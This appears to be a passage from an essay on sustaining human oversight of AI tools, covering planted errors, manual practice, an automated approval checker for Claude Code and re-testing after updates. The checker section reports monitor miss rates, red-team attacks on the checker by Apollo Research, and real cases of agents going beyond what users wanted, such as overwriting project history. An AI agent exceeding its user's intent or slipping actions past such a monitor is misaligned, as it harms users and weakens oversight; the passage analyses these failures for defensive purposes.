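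Planting errors would let the firm estimate how many errors the analyst misses, which Dodge's plan does not show. Suppose she catches only 13.6% of the planted errors and finds real ones in 2.7% of the results she checks. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a true error rate of about 20%. The firm would then know that she needs a better way of checking rather than more checks of the same kind.

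The two extra checks take her only six minutes a week, but the colleague has to invent convincing errors and make sure none reaches a client. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. If they are all altered dates, she may learn to look for altered dates and miss an omitted clause.

Software companies could do the same with approval prompts. Every few hundred prompts, a product could show consenting users a fake dangerous command, as Anthropic's experiment did, and tell them immediately if they approved it. These users would have something of their own to protect, unlike hired testers in a mock environment.

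### Adjustable output and practice without the system

Pauses and planted errors make a system more tiresome to use, so some people may stop using it. Letting them adjust its output makes this less likely. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, about a third of participants chose to use a statistical model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could make limited changes.

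This remedy suits forecasting systems and planning software better than chatbots, whose answers users can already edit. It also doesn't encourage people to look for errors, and users can make a correct output worse by changing it. A firm that used Dodge's plan would have to record corrections separately from changes made for taste, because otherwise an analyst who often reworded summaries would seem to be finding many errors.

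Regular work without the system addresses a different threat, the loss of the skill that checking requires. For example, in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. A year later, Stephen Casner and co-workers tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

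Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew did worse on the test's mental tasks. This suggests that practice should cover judgement as well as routine operation, and that following along during automated work may preserve some skill. But this was a single test of a small group, so it can't show how much practice would have prevented the problems.

If summarising a contract by hand takes the analyst 25 minutes, two a week would take 50 minutes. The exercise would also be a thorough check of the system if she chose the contracts at random and wrote her own summaries before looking at the system's. It would still take more time per error caught than any other remedy here, and a manager under pressure could cancel it for months before anyone noticed a difference in the work.

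### Handing approval to an automated check

A firm can also stop asking people to make routine checks. This became the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's engineers, actions that only read files go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later. For riskier actions, an AI model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans toward blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it was going to block.

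The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the checker blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the job.

This seems only to move the problem from the agent to the checker, which comes from the same company and may share the agent's blind spots. The user now has to decide how far to trust the checker, and if nobody checks it, the user still ends up relying fully on the system.

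The new question is easier to answer in one respect, because engineers can run the checker on thousands of cases whose answers they know. In Anthropic's tests, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Because the miss rate differed between the two kinds of danger, a user has to decide how far to trust the checker for each kind, as she does with the agent.

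In most of the misses the engineers examined, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users can reduce this risk by saying clearly what the agent must not do.

Outside testers can also help. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the checker with artificial examples and shared some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, its miss rate on the full set of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so 7% is not an estimate of the checker's miss rate in normal use.

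Having a person review the commands that the checker allows would add little if the person behaved like the testers in Anthropic's experiment. The checker let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and testers rejected only 6 (5%) of those, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone. Testers rejected 15% of the dangerous commands that the checker caught, so some of the same commands were apparently hard for both to recognise.

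Sampling the checker's approvals would not work well either, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the checker misses 17% of them. About one in 5,900 approved actions would then be dangerous. A user who read one in ten approvals and recognised 13.6% of the dangerous ones they read would catch one dangerous action for every 430,000 approved. At five seconds per approval, catching that one would take about 60 hours of reading. Running known dangerous commands past the checker is a much faster way to learn what it misses.

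Users can learn little about the checker's quality from the blocks they see, and they don't see the dangerous actions it approved. With the same numbers, 1,000 actions produce about four false alarms and 0.8 correct blocks. A user who notices mostly false alarms may start to overrule the checker, while one who assumes every block prevented harm may trust it too much.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Like Dodge's plan, this rule increases supervision after bad results. But it relies on human reviewers, who catch few dangerous commands, and it often takes effect late in a long session, when the testers caught the fewest. If nobody is present to give approval, the software stops the agent, which may be safer.

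Anthropic's engineers call switching to the automated check "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and they advise people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Under this advice, trust is partial and limited by domain, and people have fewer decisions to make, each more worth their attention, such as whether to accept the agent's plan.

The check costs little to run, and Anthropic has stopped charging most subscribers for it. Business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes, although this may be because keener users switched it on sooner. Its performance did not decline over a session, because software doesn't get tired. It could still decline over the years if agents begin to make mistakes that its designers did not anticipate.

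### Re-testing after an update

An update can make a system's past results a poor guide to its current performance, even when the product's name stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. Anyone who stopped checking such answers in April because the March results were good would have had no warning of the drop.

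The analyst could treat each new version as a new system and restart Dodge's plan. If her checks are accurate, a version that is wrong 10% of the time has a 4% chance of getting its first 30 results right. Before returning to checking only a sample, she would check an average of about 35 results if the new version's error rate is 1%, and about 73 if it is 5%. She would have to do this after every update, perhaps every month.

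Her firm could instead keep a set of old tasks with known answers and run each new version on them before anyone uses it. The set has to be fairly large. Suppose the old version was wrong 5% of the time, and the firm raises an alarm if the new one gets at least 10 of 100 tasks wrong. The firm would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time if the error rate hadn't changed, but would miss the problem almost half the time if the rate had doubled to 10%. With 300 tasks and an alarm at 23 or more errors, it would detect the doubling about nine times in ten.

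At a minute per comparison, 300 tasks take five hours, which is too long for one analyst but reasonable for a firm with 50. The firm also has to keep the tasks private, because a developer might otherwise train on them. It has to replace some of the tasks as the work changes.

Gagan Bansal and co-workers showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that people who have learned when to overrule an AI can do worse after an update that makes it more accurate. Say the analyst checks only termination clauses and catches all ten of the AI's errors there. If an update removes those ten errors but introduces five in the payment terms, the error rate halves, but clients receive five errors instead of none. The firm should therefore compare the two versions by type of error and tell its analysts what has changed.

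Users can't do any of this if they don't know that an update has happened. Utah's draft law would make hospitals write down which version of each AI tool they are running and who is told when it fails. A smaller firm could ask its supplier for advance notice of changes, or keep using a fixed version until it has tested the next one.
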